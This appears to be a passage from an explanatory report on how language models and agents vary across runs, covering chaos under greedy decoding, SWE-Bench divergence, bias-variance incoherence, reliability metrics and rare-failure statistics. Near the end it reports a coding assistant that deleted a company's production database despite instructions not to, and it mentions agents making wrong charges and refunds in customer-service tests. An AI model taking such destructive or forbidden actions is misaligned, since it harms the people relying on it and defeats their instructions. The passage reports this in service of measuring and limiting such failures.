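The Lyapunov exponent, the growth rate of an arbitrarily small difference, has a clear meaning for the averaged loop, whose state can change by any amount. Its meaning is less clear for text, which can't change by less than one token. Under greedy decoding, a small enough numerical difference leaves the next token unchanged unless there is an exact tie, and a large enough one changes it to a different token. A greedy model with a finite vocabulary and a limited context would eventually repeat itself if it ran forever, though perhaps only after an extremely long time.

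In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) nevertheless argue that language models show the main signs of chaos. They slightly altered the embeddings of a prompt for a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and compared the greedy outputs. In about 90% of pairs, the difference between hidden states stayed small or shrank until one token changed. The runs then separated suddenly. An exponential curve generally fitted this pattern poorly, and they acknowledge that discrete tokens prevent a robust estimate of the exponent. They suggest measuring the time until the first differing token instead.

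That measure is useful, but runs can separate early without chaos. The altered prompt stays in the context, so it can affect every later prediction even if its effect doesn't grow from step to step. When Jaca and colleagues limited attention to a window of intermediate size, the runs never separated, because the altered prompt left the window before it had changed a token.

The effect of finer rounding provides another test. FP32 has 16 more bits of precision than BF16, so its rounding errors are about 65,000 times smaller. In a chaotic loop, the prediction horizon grows only with the logarithm of precision. With an exponent of 0.3 per step, the median among chaotic loops in one of the maps by Jones, 16 extra bits would delay separation by

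$$\frac{16\ln 2}{0.3} \approx 37 \text{ steps}.$$

Suppose instead that rounding errors don't build up, and that the gap between the two leading logits is below a small value $\epsilon$ with probability $c\,\epsilon$. An error of size $\epsilon$ then changes about one token in every $1/(c\,\epsilon)$, so 16 extra bits of precision would make the stretch of identical tokens about 65,000 times longer.

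The results from Yuan and colleagues fit the second account much better. In FP32, both reasoning models wrote AIME responses of the same length under all 12 configurations, although a response could be up to 32,768 tokens long. Greedily decoded text is therefore very sensitive to near-ties between tokens, but this evidence doesn't show the steady exponential growth of small differences that defines chaos.

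Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, use "chaos" in yet another sense. They made tiny changes to an input and measured the effect on a single pass through the layers. Most changes had no effect, but a few caused sudden jumps. Even a small jump gives an enormous growth factor when divided by the tiny change in the input. When they brought the scores of the two leading tokens almost level, the top token differed between about 16% of pairs of neighbouring points. Rounding therefore makes the choice of token irregular near a tie, but a single pass contains no feedback from one token to the next.

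### Variation between runs of an agent

When two runs of an agent first differ by a token, that difference may lead one of them to open another file, whose contents then enter its context. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They combined three open models with two sets of agent software and ran each setup ten times. Runs on the same task often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens. Each setup's best and worst overall scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce the variation.

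The table shows how much the outcome on a single task could change. All figures are percentages of tasks.

| Model | Average success in one run | Solved in at least one of five runs | Solved in all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4 | 52.9 | 15.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5 | 76.2 | 49.1 |

If DeepSWE-preview had had the same 34.4% chance of solving every task, it would have solved 88% of tasks at least once and only 0.5% every time. Much of the outcome therefore depends on the task, as in METR's tests, and a developer can learn from a few runs which tasks an agent reliably solves or fails. For the other tasks, the developer can use past runs only to estimate the probability of success.

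The more decisions an agent makes, the more opportunities there are for its runs to diverge. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, found that results varied most on tasks that involved several applications. On one task, an agent scored zero in one run and completed the first application's part in another run.

### Errors that repeat and errors that don't

An unpredictable outcome can still come with a predictable mistake. A model that always misreads the timeout as 300 seconds has one faulty belief, while a model that reports 3, 300 and 3,000 on different runs has no stable one. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate these cases by splitting the error into bias, the part that repeats across runs, and variance, the part that changes:

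$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}.$$

For a software test that an agent passes with probability $p$, the average squared error is $1-p$, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$. Incoherence is then $p$. A test that the agent never passes counts as pure bias, whether the agent lacks the skill or is pursuing the wrong goal, because incoherence measures only whether errors repeat.

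The researchers usually took at least 30 samples per question from models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. Incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Among responses to the same question, the longer half was also more incoherent, with little difference in accuracy, so the tendency to reason longer on hard questions doesn't fully explain the pattern.

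But with a larger reasoning budget, all but one of the models became slightly less incoherent. Unusually long reasoning may therefore be a sign that a run has hit difficulty, rather than the cause of its inconsistency. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose with size, and the rise was noisy.

Averaging several answers, like voting, doesn't remove a mistake that all the answers share. If half of the error is variance, averaging ten independent answers removes 45% of the total error. Hägele and colleagues note that agents often can't use this method, because they can't undo actions in the world.

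They conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The evidence for this forecast is limited, partly because the tasks had clear correct answers. Incoherence is also a share of the error, so it can rise without consistent errors becoming less dangerous. The researchers still expect bias to dominate if developers train highly capable models towards badly specified goals.

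### Measuring an agent's reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures in four groups, based on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The table gives one measure from each group. All run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Group | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs agree | Average of $(2\hat p-1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the success rate on a task |
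| Robustness | Whether success survives changed conditions | Accuracy with reworded instructions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | 1 minus the average of $(c-y)^2$, where $c$ is its confidence and $y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | How often and how badly it breaks rules | 1 minus the violation rate times the average severity |

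One study ran 15 models released over 24 months, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task. Overall reliability improved moderately on 26 customer-service tasks and barely on 165 research tasks, although accuracy rose much more. Agents tended to choose the same types of action from run to run but in a different order. Newer models broke fewer rules, but many models still did worse when given reworded instructions.

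The newer models' confidence matched their average success rate better, but on the research tasks it had not become better at separating successes from failures. An agent that states 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but a user can't use its confidence to decide which results to check. The agents also gave their confidence only after finishing, so it could help someone review a result but not predict it.

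The consistency score has two weaknesses. First, an agent that always fails scores 1, so the score can fall as an agent improves. If the chance of success on every task rises from 10% to 50%, true consistency drops from 0.64 to 0. This may partly explain why smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues attribute that result to larger models having more ways to solve a task. Second, the score is estimated from only five runs, so a task with an exactly even chance of success would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

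Reliability is worth measuring separately because agents with the same accuracy can differ in how predictably they fail. One may always fail on the same tasks, which a developer can find and exclude, while another fails on different tasks each time. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this difference disappears at perfect accuracy. Variety can also be useful, for example in brainstorming, so they suggest leaving out measures that don't suit the purpose. Their results come from only two benchmarks, with one set of agent software for each, and a language model judged the safety violations.

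### Failure rates and rare failures

Individual outcomes can vary widely while their average stays stable. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports success rates between 17.3% and 18.7% across six runs of an early coding agent, although the agent solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once. Detecting small differences between agents still requires repeated runs. If each agent's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as in several setups that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the difference between single runs of two agents has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so a two-point improvement could easily be chance. Averaging ten runs of each agent lowers the standard deviation of the difference to 0.7 points.

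A measured rate applies only to similar tasks under similar conditions. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that rankings of agents can change with the sample of tasks, their difficulty and the judge. It also warns that most agent failures are harmless while a few are catastrophic, so an average failure rate is a poor measure of the possible damage.

The common kinds of failure are easier to anticipate. In the customer-service tests, wrong charges and refunds were the most frequent violation for every model, so a company could have a separate program check each amount. Rare failures are much harder to rule out. If 130 independent runs contain no severe violation, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a violation. Rabanser and colleagues describe a coding assistant that deleted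 a company's production database despite instructions not to. Removing an agent's permission to delete the database is more practical than estimating how often it would do so.
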